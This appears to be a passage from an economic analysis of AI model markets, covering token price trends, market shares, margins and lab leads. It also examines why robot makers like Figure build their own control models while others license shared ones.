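The labs will also face larger companies in these markets. Microsoft already has the customers and could put any model that is good and cheap enough into its products. Even if the labs succeed, their profit will come from their own products rather than the models underneath. A company that needs only model access, as many robot makers might, could still buy it cheaply if the labs kept selling it.

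### Using AI to make a lead last

The leading labs have kept overtaking one another, but a lab whose AI could do much of its research might stay in front. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and the company warns in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

Suppose lab A is three months ahead of lab B, where a month means the progress either lab could make in that time without AI. A's model doubles the speed of its research, while B's weaker model makes B only 50% faster. After a year, A has made 24 months of progress and B has made 18, so A's lead has grown from three months to nine. It would keep growing for as long as A's model gave it the larger boost.

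But B's model improves too. At its faster pace, B needs two months to reach the point where A started. If B's research then doubles in speed as A's did, B will stay two months behind. Those two months would cover more progress than before, so A might be able to charge more during them, but its lead would not become permanent. B could do better if A sold its best model, because B could use it in its own research. A therefore has a reason to keep its strongest models to itself, though it would lose the revenue from selling them.

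Chips also limit how much AI can speed up research. If a lab spends half its research time writing code and half waiting for experiments to run, AI that wrote code instantly would only double the pace. A lab with more chips could run more experiments at once, so an advantage in automated research may depend on having more computing power.

No earlier technology could do research on its own successor, so the lack of a historical precedent, which Narayanan and Kapur cite, is weak evidence against a developer pulling decisively ahead. But Lambert, writing in Interconnects, expects fast progress to continue across the industry and calls claims of an unassailable advantage from self-improvement "overblown".

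Money could also help a leader stay ahead, even without a breakthrough in automated research. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, expected in July that Anthropic would spend its margins on new models and extend its lead over open and closed competitors. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic then struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, after a period when its models compared less well with rivals'. Anthropic's mid-2026 lead did not sustain itself, though we can't tell from one quarter what stronger research tools will do.

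### What each argument predicts

All four arguments imply high margins while chips are scarce, so high margins alone cannot show which of them is right. Their predictions differ once chips become easier to rent. If none of the arguments holds, margins should then shrink at every lab, and customers should move to whichever good model is cheapest.

| Source of pricing power | What should happen to prices | What should happen to market shares |
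|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips | Token prices and margins fall at every lab once chips are plentiful | Labs with the most computing capacity gain customers during the shortage |
| Reliability on long or risky jobs | Frontier models stay much more expensive than open ones, even when chips are plentiful | A few labs take most of the revenue, while open models handle a growing share of tokens |
| Products that are hard to leave | API prices fall towards cost, while prices for products hold up | Customers stay when a rival releases a better model |
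| Automated research | The leader can hold or raise its prices while others cut theirs | One lab gains share with each new model |

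## What prices, market shares and profits show so far

Suppliers publish what they charge per token, so predictions about prices are the easiest to check. In June 2020 OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3. By February 2025 Google was charging 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far more capable model. Du calls this a 600-fold fall, but it overstates the fall in a typical price because it compares an expensive early model with one of the cheapest later ones. It also doesn't show whether suppliers' costs fell just as fast.

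### Prices at each level

Du collected about 60 model prices from 2020 to early 2026 and sorted them into three tiers to see whether prices fall at different rates for cheap and expensive models. Du then fitted a curve to each tier, assuming that prices fall by the same percentage every year. For economy models, the fitted curve is P₀e^(−0.629t), where P₀ is the starting price and t is the time in years. This gives a half-life, the time a price takes to halve, of 1.10 years.

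| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Prices in the sample | Half-life | Fall per year | Share of price variation the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 23 | 1.10 years | 47% | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 25 | 1.55 years | 36% | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 12 | 3.59 years | 18% | 3% |

Flagship prices show almost no trend, which fits the view that the leading labs will keep their pricing power, but the way Du sorted the models helps produce that result. A model that launches below $5 does not count as a flagship, however good it is, so flagship prices are bound to look high and flat. Du also names GPT-4 as an example of a flagship, yet uses its $30 price to illustrate the fall in mid-tier prices. In that sequence, the price halved about every six months, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.1 at $2 in April 2025. With only 12 flagship prices, moving one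 family of models between tiers could change the trend.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared the prices of models of similar ability by matching prices on the routing service OpenRouter with scores on an index of benchmark results. The lowest price for a model of GPT-4's ability fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet closed models rarely changed price after launch, and a new version usually cost about the same as the one it replaced. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, cost about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Customers kept moving to better models, so the average price they paid for input tokens stayed close to $1 per million throughout 2025.

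So customers who needed the best model paid about the same each year for a better one, while those who needed only what the best models could do two years earlier paid almost nothing.

This pattern weakened in 2026. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bill payments, can see what American businesses spend. In July, Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reported no broad price cuts by the big American labs. By September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced a series of price cuts, and the average price businesses paid per million tokens had fallen 41% from its March peak, from $1.15 to 68 cents. By November it had fallen a further 21% in a month, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Ara Kharazian, who runs Ramp's index, told Fortune (2026) that tokens were starting to behave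 more like a commodity.

Part of the fall came from customers choosing cheaper models. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to about 45% in September, when they accounted for about 68% of spending. The September figures imply that a frontier token cost roughly 2.6 times as much as the average token from other models. At that price ratio, the shift would have lowered the average price by about 7%, so most of the 41% fall probably came from price cuts and discounts, such as the lower rates suppliers charge for text a model has already processed.

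None of this shows that prices are approaching cost. Du attributes nearly all of the fall in cost to better software and model design and none to cheaper chips, but the software share is a residual, the part that the measured inputs don't explain. Du's separate measure of efficiency also uses price in place of cost, so a company that halved its price by accepting a thinner margin would look twice as efficient.

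### Market shares

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal sellers score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Du calculates that the HHI for language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, which is like going from about two equal sellers to about five. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% in 18 months.

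Du had no sales volumes and estimated the shares from other indicators, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Du also calls the market only moderately concentrated, using 2,500 as the threshold for high concentration. American regulators lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023, and by their standard the market is still highly concentrated.

Demirer and colleagues found that the market is much more concentrated within particular uses than overall. On OpenRouter in 2025, programming, health and marketing each had an HHI between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation was close to 8,000. A company choosing a model for one job therefore has fewer serious sellers to choose from than the whole-market figure suggests.

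But the leaders changed during 2025. Anthropic had about half of all OpenRouter tokens early in the year, Google had more than 40% by the middle of the year, and Elon Musk's xAI took a large share from both in late August. None of the ten most-used models in December had existed in February. Such turnover is a better sign of competition than a low HHI, because a concentrated market can still be competitive. Two sellers of identical products with equal market shares would have a high HHI of 5,000, but in Bertrand's theory they would make no profit.

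OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and young companies, and about half of its recent traffic was programming. Surveys of larger businesses differ on which company leads. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures that put Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40% in 2025, up from 12% in 2023, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. A survey by the venture capital firm a16z put OpenAI's share at about 56%. Menlo Ventures, whose survey produced the 40% figure, has invested in Anthropic, and a16z has invested in OpenAI. Both sets of figures show OpenAI losing share and Anthropic gaining it.

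### Do buyers treat models as substitutes?

If buyers saw rival models as equivalent, a good new model would take customers from its competitors. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use on OpenRouter around three launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped at once, and use of rival models barely changed. Two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained users quickly without any obvious drop in use of other models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues later examined six launches. New Claude models again mostly replaced other Claude models, while cheap, fast models seemed to attract new use.

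Programmers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was cheaper and scored higher on a coding benchmark. Gemini cost $1.25 per million input tokens and scored 72.9%, while Claude cost $3 and scored 60.4%. Fradkin could not tell whether Claude was better in ways the benchmark did not measure or whether people were used to it and their tools worked well with it. The comparison is also imperfect, because Google at first offered only a free version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a usage limit. Anthropic later lost its lead in programming on OpenRouter to Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap and fast coding model that xAI released in August 2025.

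Demirer and colleagues also measured how much price matters when the product is identical. Any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model, and 90 hosting companies had appeared on OpenRouter by December 2025. When one of them cut its price by 10% relative to others hosting the same model, the number of tokens it processed rose by about 12%. In Bertrand's theory, the host would have taken the whole market. But hosts differ in speed and reliability, and a cheap one may run out of capacity. If price has such a modest effect among hosts of the same model, a lack of mass switching between OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence that their models differ.

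Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models still handled 80% of OpenRouter's tokens on average, even though they cost about six times as much and scored only about 10% higher on important benchmarks.

Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where customers used a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and did better on the benchmarks. Moving all of those customers to the open model would have saved 57% to 80% of what people spent on OpenRouter in 2025. Applied to the whole market, the saving would be about $24.8 billion a year, though this is a large extrapolation because OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the market.

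The $24.8 billion is best read as a measure of how much customers value things benchmarks leave out. Nagle and Yue list switching costs, brand trust and reluctance to use foreign models, but could not separate their effects. Nagle told MIT Sloan that switching can be expensive and that the estimate leaves out this cost. Quality may also matter, if closed models are more reliable on real work than their scores suggest.

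Open models have gained ground since then. Their share of OpenRouter tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December, according to Demirer and colleagues. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports a later share of 69.1%, counting only tokens that could be classified as open or closed. At that share, if closed models still cost six times as much per token, they would receive nearly three-quarters of the spending, down from about 96% when they handled 80% of tokens.

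Ordinary businesses appear to use open models much less. Ramp estimates open-model use from the share of companies that pay for a routing service, which in September was only 6.4% of the AI-buying companies in its data. The true share could be lower, because these services also sell closed models, or higher, because the estimate misses companies that run open models through a large cloud provider.

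### Do customers switch suppliers?

Few businesses switch model providers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that 11% of business teams did so in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. High switching costs could explain this pattern, but so could labs catching up with one another so quickly that switching is pointless. Kharazian, in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, describes the cost of switching between Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools as minimal.

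Businesses have been adding AI suppliers. Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, found that 16% of companies in Ramp's data paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier. In October 2026, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for any AI product. The shares for the two labs add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of companies must have paid both, which is at least half of those that bought AI.

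A company that already pays two labs can move work between them without finding a new supplier, which should make it easier to respond to a price cut. But the index behind these figures treats any payment during the month as adoption, so a $20 subscription counts as much as a million-dollar contract (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

Usage records suggest that companies that use a second model often give it little work. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of companies using more than one model in a month through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of those companies still gave more than 90% of their use to a single model. Azure sold few popular models besides OpenAI's at the time, so this is better evidence of how companies choose among OpenAI's models than of how they choose between labs. Kharazian's payment data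 covers rival labs but not how companies divide their work among them. Neither source shows how much of a company's work would move if one lab raised its price by 10%.

### How long does a lead last?

Researchers usually measure the lead of closed models over open ones in months. They count the time between the release of the best open model and the release of the first closed model that scored as high. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, for example, the open model GLM-5.2 matches the score that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 3.4 months earlier.

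Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of model ability, estimates that open models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis scores and finds a recent lag of about two to three and a half months, down from almost ten in December 2024. The gap narrowed as DeepSeek, MiniMax and other Chinese developers began releasing models close behind the frontier.

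These estimates depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months when the questions were public, but eight to ten months when they were private. Models may have seen public questions during training, or their developers may have worked towards those tests. If open models benefit more from this, indexes that rely on public benchmarks understate how far they trail the frontier.

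Even a three-month lag can be valuable to a closed lab, because models have short commercial lives. Fradkin found that use of a new model settles within a few weeks of launch, and Demirer and colleagues found that the most-used model usually keeps its position for only a few months. By the time an open model arrives three months late, the closed model's successor may already be out. A lab can charge extra during much of a model's useful life, provided it releases a better one before the open version catches up.

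Staying ahead requires continual spending on new models, and rival labs are closer behind the leader than open models are. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each held the top score for about a year. Since April 2024, new models have taken first place more often, usually with smaller improvements.

### Revenue and margins

In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026, including money paid to companies that resell other companies' models. That is about a sixth of the $650 billion a year that J.P. Morgan thought would be needed for a 10% return on the new data centres.

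How much of it the labs keep depends on their margins. PitchBook estimates Anthropic's margin at 44%, while SemiAnalysis puts it at more than 70%. The two estimates may partly measure different things, because a company-wide margin can include the cost of free users and other expenses that a margin on serving models leaves out. Neither includes the cost of research or of training the next model.

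The difference matters when prices fall. A supplier with a 44% margin spends 56 cents for every $1 of revenue. If its price dropped by 41%, as Ramp's average did between March and September, and its costs stayed the same, its margin would shrink to about 5%. A supplier that started with a 70% margin would still have one of about 49%.

Use has recently grown only just fast enough to keep revenue rising. In October, Ramp's customers increased their spending on tokens by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, according to Kharazian. If each lab's average price fell by the 21% that Ramp recorded over about the same month, customers must have bought 27% to 29% more tokens. A lab in that position would have had to cut its cost per token by about 20% in a month to keep its gross profit steady. Some of that saving would have come automatically, since cheaper models usually cost less to run.

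OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80%, so either Luna's margin was above 80%, its costs fell sharply, or OpenAI is accepting losses to win customers. If the margin had been 70%, for example, a model that sold for $1 would have cost 30 cents to run. It would now sell for less than 20 cents, and OpenAI would lose money on every sale unless it cut the running cost by more than a third.

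Large cost savings are plausible because Nvidia's newer chips produce tokens much more cheaply. But a seller with loyal customers and no close rival would have had little reason to pass on so much of the saving. The cut is therefore good evidence that OpenAI was competing for customers, but little can be inferred from it about OpenAI's profits.

### Cheap models and frontier models

Hosting open models is the closest thing to a commodity business in this market, because many companies sell the same product. In Demirer and colleagues' data, weighted by use, open-model prices changed in 10.5% of weeks, compared with 0.9% for closed models. But some hosts charged far more than others for the same model, so buyers do not choose on price alone.

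Cheap closed models are moving in the same direction. Ramp found that cheaper standard models, such as Anthropic's Sonnet series, were driving the growth in tokens, and some businesses had made them the default for their staff. In October, customer support accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian expects much of this work to go to fast, inexpensive models.

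Buyers still pay more for frontier models. These models took 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than in September. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending Kharazian could classify, and coding involves long chains of steps, where a small gain in reliability is worth the most.

However, high stakes alone do not seem to produce a high price. Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter's customers paid an average of 16 cents per million input tokens for legal work and $1.40 for search engine optimisation (making web pages rank higher in search results). Large law firms may behave differently.

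The chip shortage may account for part of the frontier premium, which also depends on a small group of buyers. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. Businesses in that 1% spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI in October, while the median company spent $16.32. Most of these heavy spenders are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital, so a fall in funding or a change in how programmers work could lead many of them to cut back at the same time.

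## Why some robotics companies build their own models

Figure used OpenAI's models for about a year, then dropped them, partly because language models were becoming more alike. That is an odd reason to start building models, since a product with many suppliers should be cheap to buy.

### Figure's break with OpenAI

Figure announced its partnership with OpenAI in February 2024. *OpenAI wants to implant its ChatGPT-style tech into humanoid robots* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that OpenAI would build specialised models for Figure's humanoids, probably based on its existing language, image and video models. Figure hoped these would let its robots "process and reason from language" and bring them to market sooner. The companies did not disclose the terms. On the same day, Figure announced $675 million of funding from investors including Microsoft, Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and OpenAI's startup fund, so its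 model supplier also owned part of the company.

Brett Adcock, Figure's founder, ended the company's partnership with OpenAI in February 2025 and gave two reasons, which The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI* (2025) quotes. He said language models were "getting smarter yet more commoditized" and had become the smallest part of Figure's problem, while designing models that could control a robot at high speed was much harder. He also said Figure could not outsource its robots' AI "for the same reason we can't outsource our hardware".

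The first reason rests on the premise that general models are a commodity and control models are scarce. This explains why Figure no longer needed OpenAI in particular, but Figure could still have bought a control model from a specialist. The case for building one depends on the second reason, that a robot and its control model have to come from the same company.

Figure's first Helix model, released later that month, followed this division, since Figure built only the control half from its own work.

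### What Figure has built since

Helix 02 started from a ready-made vision-language model and extended control from the upper body to the whole robot. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Figure started its September 2026 model, Helix 2.5, from random parameters and pretrained it only on Index, its own collection of recordings of people going about everyday activities. So Figure no longer starts from the commodity that Adcock described, and now also pays to train the general part of the model.

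Figure tested Helix 2.5 in the San Francisco Bay Area, in 30 rented homes that the robots had never been in. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed or fold towels. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without a person stepping in for safety. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. An otherwise identical model without the Index pretraining managed about 9%. Figure had trained the robots on these three tasks in other places, so the test measured whether they could do familiar tasks in a new home.

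The gap between 9% and 56% shows that pretraining on Index data is much better than no pretraining. It does not show that Index is better than a free vision-language model, which is the comparison a robot maker needs when deciding whether to copy Figure. Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a version of Helix 02 trained in the places where it was tested, and reported that Helix 2.5 reached similar success with half as much task-specific data. This comparison is more relevant, but the two models also differ in other ways.

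Adcock (2026) posted four hours of video from the homes, but Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) notes that Figure's home demonstrations have not been independently tested. Competitors say Helix 2.5 does not generalise at all, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Adcock said in November that he hoped a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, but he would not promise it.

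### Fitting the model to the robot

A control model learns from a particular robot's sensors and moves that robot's motors. Figure's current robot, Figure 03, has cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that can detect a force of three grams (Fox, 2026, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*). The control model described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reads all of these sensors and moves every joint. A model trained on robots without palm cameras would need retraining before it could use the palm images.

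Delay matters too. The fast half of the first Helix sends 22 to 29 commands between updates from the slow half, and the scene changes a little in the meantime. Figure therefore trained the two halves on images taken slightly apart, and matched the gap to the delay it measured on the robot's own chips. Training on images from the same instant would have taught the fast half to rely on fresher information than it gets when the robot is running. A slower chip or a bigger model would change the delay, and Figure might have to retrain the model.

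Somebody therefore has to adapt the model to each robot, but the robot's maker could hire a supplier to do it. Owning the model helps most while the hardware keeps changing, because the company's engineers can adapt the model to a new hand without negotiating with another company. Figure unveiled three robots between 2023 and 2025 and has designed a fourth, so this matters more to Figure than it would to a company that sold the same arm for ten years.

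### Keeping the data and avoiding a rival

A working robot can record what it saw, what it did and whether it succeeded. If a supplier's model runs the robot, the supplier will want those recordings to improve the model, which it also sells to the robot maker's competitors. Suppose five makers license the same model and all send back their recordings. Each gets a better model than it could have trained on its own recordings, but none gains an advantage over the other four. The maker with the largest fleet has the most to lose from this arrangement.

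Sacra's investor research report *Figure's Helix Threatens Model Layer* describes Helix as a serious threat to General Intuition, a company that hopes to supply models to others. Sacra thinks the best robot model may be one that comes built into the robot, learns from that robot's mistakes and is included in a single monthly price.

A supplier may also become a competitor. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020 but was rebuilding one when Figure left. McKay reports in *Figure AI Ends OpenAI Partnership to Focus on In-House Robot Intelligence* that OpenAI had invested in 1X, a Norwegian humanoid maker, begun hiring for its first robot hardware jobs, and filed a trademark application that mentioned humanoid robots. Adcock did not give any of this as a reason for leaving, though The Decoder suggests the timing may not have been a coincidence.

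A supplier can also cut a customer off, as OpenAI did with Cursor. A software company can often switch to another model, but a robot maker with machines already in people's homes would have to adapt a new model to the robots' sensors and motors and test it for safety before the robots could work again.

### The hold-up problem

Even a supplier that has no plans to compete can exploit a customer that depends on it. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Oliver Williamson, who developed the theory from the 1970s onwards, pointed out that a buyer that can choose among many suppliers before it signs a contract may have only one afterwards, because it has made investments that are useless with any other supplier.

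Suppose two suppliers, A and B, offer equally good control models for $2,000 per robot per year. A robot maker plans to run 2,000 robots for five years, and each robot would earn $4,000 a year after the fee. The maker chooses A and spends $30 million to record demonstrations, adjust its sensors and run safety tests with A's model. The robots should earn $40 million over the five years, leaving a profit of $10 million.

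Once the maker has spent the money, A raises its price. Moving to B would cost another $30 million, or $3,000 per robot per year, so A can charge almost $5,000 before the maker would gain by switching. At that price each robot earns about $1,000 a year and the fleet earns $10 million in total. The maker keeps paying because $10 million is better than nothing, but it has lost $20 million overall. A maker that expected this would not have designed its robot around A's model.

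A and B competed on price before the maker chose, but that made no difference afterwards. Control models could therefore be close to a commodity for a company choosing its first one and still be expensive for a company renewing. The danger shrinks as models become easier to adapt. If moving to B cost $15 million, A could add only $1,500 to its price. Figure's finding that Helix 2.5 needs half as much task-specific data suggests that adaptation is getting cheaper, which would weaken this reason for owning a model.

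Even if the maker got A to guarantee its price for five years, A could stop supporting an older version of the robot's hand or give its best model to another customer first. No contract can cover every such case. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that ownership matters because the owner of an asset decides everything the contract leaves open.

Their theory also implies that if the robot maker buys A, the people who built A's model will have less reason to improve it, because the robot maker will control what they get for their work. The side whose effort matters more should therefore own the model. If robot models improve mostly through general machine learning research, the model company should stay independent. If they improve mostly through detailed knowledge of one robot, the robot maker should own the model.

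Hold-up may also be less common than the theory suggests. In the textbook example, General Motors bought the rest of Fisher Body, which made its car bodies, in 1926, supposedly because Fisher had exploited an exclusive contract. Ronald Coase later examined the evidence and concluded that it had not. Suppliers also need new customers, who will be wary of a supplier known for raising prices on existing customers. A robot maker can also protect itself by starting from an open-weight model, because nobody can raise the price of a copy it has already downloaded. Figure did this with the general half of its first Helix model.

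### Do more robots make a better model?

Robotics companies that build their own models hope that selling robots will improve the models. They record their robots at work and train better models on the recordings. The robots then fail less often and can do more jobs, so customers buy more of them, and the larger fleet produces more recordings. If this deployment-data loop works, a company that gets ahead early should stay ahead, because its rivals will have fewer robots and less data.

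But the loop may weaken as the data grows. Suppose each doubling of the data cuts a robot's failure rate by a fifth. A company with ten times as much data as its rival is a little over three doublings ahead, so its robots fail about half as often. If the rival's robots fail at 10% of jobs, the leader's fail at about 5%, and customers will notice. Once the rival's failure rate falls to 1%, the leader's is about 0.5%, and many customers will not pay much for the difference unless a failure is expensive.

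The variety of the data matters as well as the amount. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations for *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* and found that robots did steadily better in unfamiliar places as the training data covered more environments and objects. Once there were enough demonstrations for one environment or object, more of the same barely helped. By that finding, a thousand robots loading the same part in the same factory would improve a model much less than a thousand robots in different homes.

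Figure has tested how much a model improves when trained on more of the company's recordings of people. 腾讯科技 reports that Figure trained four models on growing amounts of Index data, with the largest set eight times the size of the smallest. The error in predicting the robot's next movement fell so smoothly with each doubling that Figure could forecast the result for the largest set from the smaller ones. Each extra hour of data still helps less than the one before, since every doubling takes as much new data as Figure had already collected. Figure kept the size of the model fixed and measured prediction error rather than the robot's performance on tasks such as making beds.

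More important for the loop, this data comes from people rather than from robots at work. Figure planned in *Project Go-Big* to gather it with help from Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* that by November 2026, 210,000 people in 112 countries were uploading videos each week, and Figure was receiving 81 minutes of recordings every second, or about 117,000 hours a day. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would record 20,000 hours a day.

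An hour of data from a robot may be more useful than an hour of video of people, because it includes the robot's motor commands, touch readings and mistakes. But a company can collect video before it sells any robots. Figure also takes data from 51 outside producers, which may be willing to supply its competitors too.

Figure's commercial deployments have been small. *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* (周, 2026) describes Figure's 2025 trial at BMW, where one robot worked while another waited to take over when the first needed charging. In June 2026 Figure released a video of four robots in a BMW factory, and BMW said only one of them had done the work. BMW confirmed that Figure's robots had moved about 90,000 parts and helped build tens of thousands of cars. But in a 20-hour working day, one robot records only as much data as Figure's uploaders send in 15 seconds.

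Figure's results therefore support one step of the loop, that more data leads to a better model. They do not show that the data that improved Helix 2.5 came from robots working for customers, or that the improvement brought in more customers. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Figure has published few deployment numbers and that Adcock said its fleet of "well over a thousand" robots was on the company's own campus.

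### Tesla and Boston Dynamics

Tesla makes even more in-house than Figure does. It develops the models for its humanoid robot, Optimus, and designs its own AI chips. It expects to start producing its next chip in the second quarter of 2027. Tesla already collects driving data from its customers' cars, but it has not yet made robots in large numbers.

In December 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said its Optimus humanoid robot could reach large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026). Tesla is aiming for a capacity of a million robots a year at its factory in Fremont, California. *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up* (Schurman, 2026) reports a nearer target of 1,000 a week (about 52,000 a year), which is about a twentieth of that capacity.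 Musk had given the same date in October, but he did not say how many robots "at scale" would mean (Hale, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, 2026). In November he dismissed most humanoid demonstrations as staged and promised a genuine one of Optimus within a month or two.

The carmaker Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid, and plans to use most of its robots. According to *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* (Pearl, 2026), the company told investors that it would make 30,000 humanoids by 2028 and send 25,000 of them to Hyundai and Kia factories. Boston Dynamics would not have to persuade an outside customer to share recordings, so it may be better placed than Figure to test the loop in factories. But it was still far from its production target in May, when Semafor reported that it was making four Atlas robots a month, or fewer than 50 a year.

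In October Boston Dynamics appointed Rohit Prasad, who had led AI development at Amazon, as its chief executive. The company is working with outside models as well as its own, and in January it announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to use Gemini Robotics models on Atlas.

### Paying for the same research several times

If Figure, Tesla and Unitree each train a model that can fold a towel, the industry pays for the same research three times. Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing power from the cloud company Nscale, and the deal could grow to more than $6 billion. Adcock says that Figure's factory could build about 40,000 robots a year at full rate. Over five years at that rate, the $3.5 billion would come to $17,500 per robot. A supplier that spent the same amount on a model for five makers of that size could recover it by charging $3,500 per robot.

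Repeating the research cost little at first. Figure said the recordings used to train the first Helix were less than 5% of the size of earlier datasets for such models. The objection to repeating it is stronger now, because Figure does its own pretraining and expects further progress to come from more data and computing power. Figure had built just over 1,000 of its current robots by November and, according to Koetsier, has more than $2 billion in cash. That is less than it has committed to Nscale, so it will probably need to raise more money or sell many more robots.

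Having several companies try different methods has some value while nobody knows which will work. One company might rely on videos of people, another on simulation and a third on its own factories. That is a reason to have several robot models, though not one for every robot maker.

Robot makers may also doubt that they would get the savings from sharing a model. If only one supplier had a good enough model, it could charge $17,000 per robot, and a maker of Figure's planned size would still pay slightly less than it would cost to build its own. The supplier would keep nearly all of what the industry saved by not repeating the research. Robot makers would benefit only if several suppliers competed for their business or somebody gave a good model away.

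## Why others license or adapt a shared robot model

Few robot makers could afford to follow Figure. Companies around the world shipped 49,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Giving AI models bodies* (2026), in a market worth $1.5 billion, or about $30,000 a robot. Figure has committed more than twice the value of that market to computing power alone. A company that sells a few hundred robots a year has to license a model from a supplier or adapt an open-weight one.

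### The case for a specialist

Sharing the cost of research would save money even for a company of Figure's planned size, but it matters far more to small makers. In September 2026 OpenAI was offering some robotics staff base salaries of up to $500,000, according to 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026). Twenty people at that salary cost $10 million a year. A maker that sells 500 robots a year would have to recover $20,000 from each, or two-thirds of the average price. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, its founder told investors, according to 凤凰网's *王兴兴回应DeepSeek投资宇树* (2026). At that volume, it would need to recover about $1,800 from each. A supplier whose model ran 50,000 new robots a year would need $200 from each.

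Pooling data helps small makers. If ten makers sent equal amounts of data to one supplier, each would get a model trained on ten times as much data as it had sent. That would roughly halve failures if each doubling of data cuts them by a fifth. The actual gain depends on how much recordings from one robot body help to control another.

A mid-sized robot maker building its own model would probably have more trouble paying for researchers and computing power than collecting the training data. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that Nvidia trained its newest robot model, GR00T 2, on about 403,000 hours of first-person video of people, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperated robot recordings. Twelve operators working full time could make the robot recordings in a year. The video would take about 200 people working full time for a year, but Nvidia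 has already published 100,000 hours of such video that anyone can use.

### What the suppliers sell

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, has raised more than $1 billion to build models that can run on many kinds of robot. It does not sell robots. In February 2025 it published the weights and code of π0, its first model, free of charge. It reported that one to 20 hours of recordings were enough to adapt π0 to a variety of tasks. But it had developed π0 for its own robots, and warned that some attempts to adapt the model to other machines would fail.

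Publishing the weights brings in no money directly, but it lets outsiders try the model on robots that Physical Intelligence does not own and makes the company's software familiar to engineers who may later become customers or staff. But anyone can also improve the model and sell the result. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reports that Multiverse Computing shrank a later Physical Intelligence model, π0.5, by 60%. Multiverse says its version runs on a small Nvidia computer with too little memory for the original, and scores higher on three public benchmarks. To make money, Physical Intelligence has to offer something clearly better than what it has given away, such as a newer model or help with fitting one to a customer's robot.

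Skild AI, based in Pittsburgh, sells a single model, Skild Brain, to control robots of any shape. It raised $1.4 billion from investors including Nvidia, SoftBank and Jeff Bezos, according to Parekh. When Skild announced the round in January 2026, it put its 2025 revenue at about $30 million, roughly 2% of the amount raised, so its investors were betting almost entirely on future licence sales.

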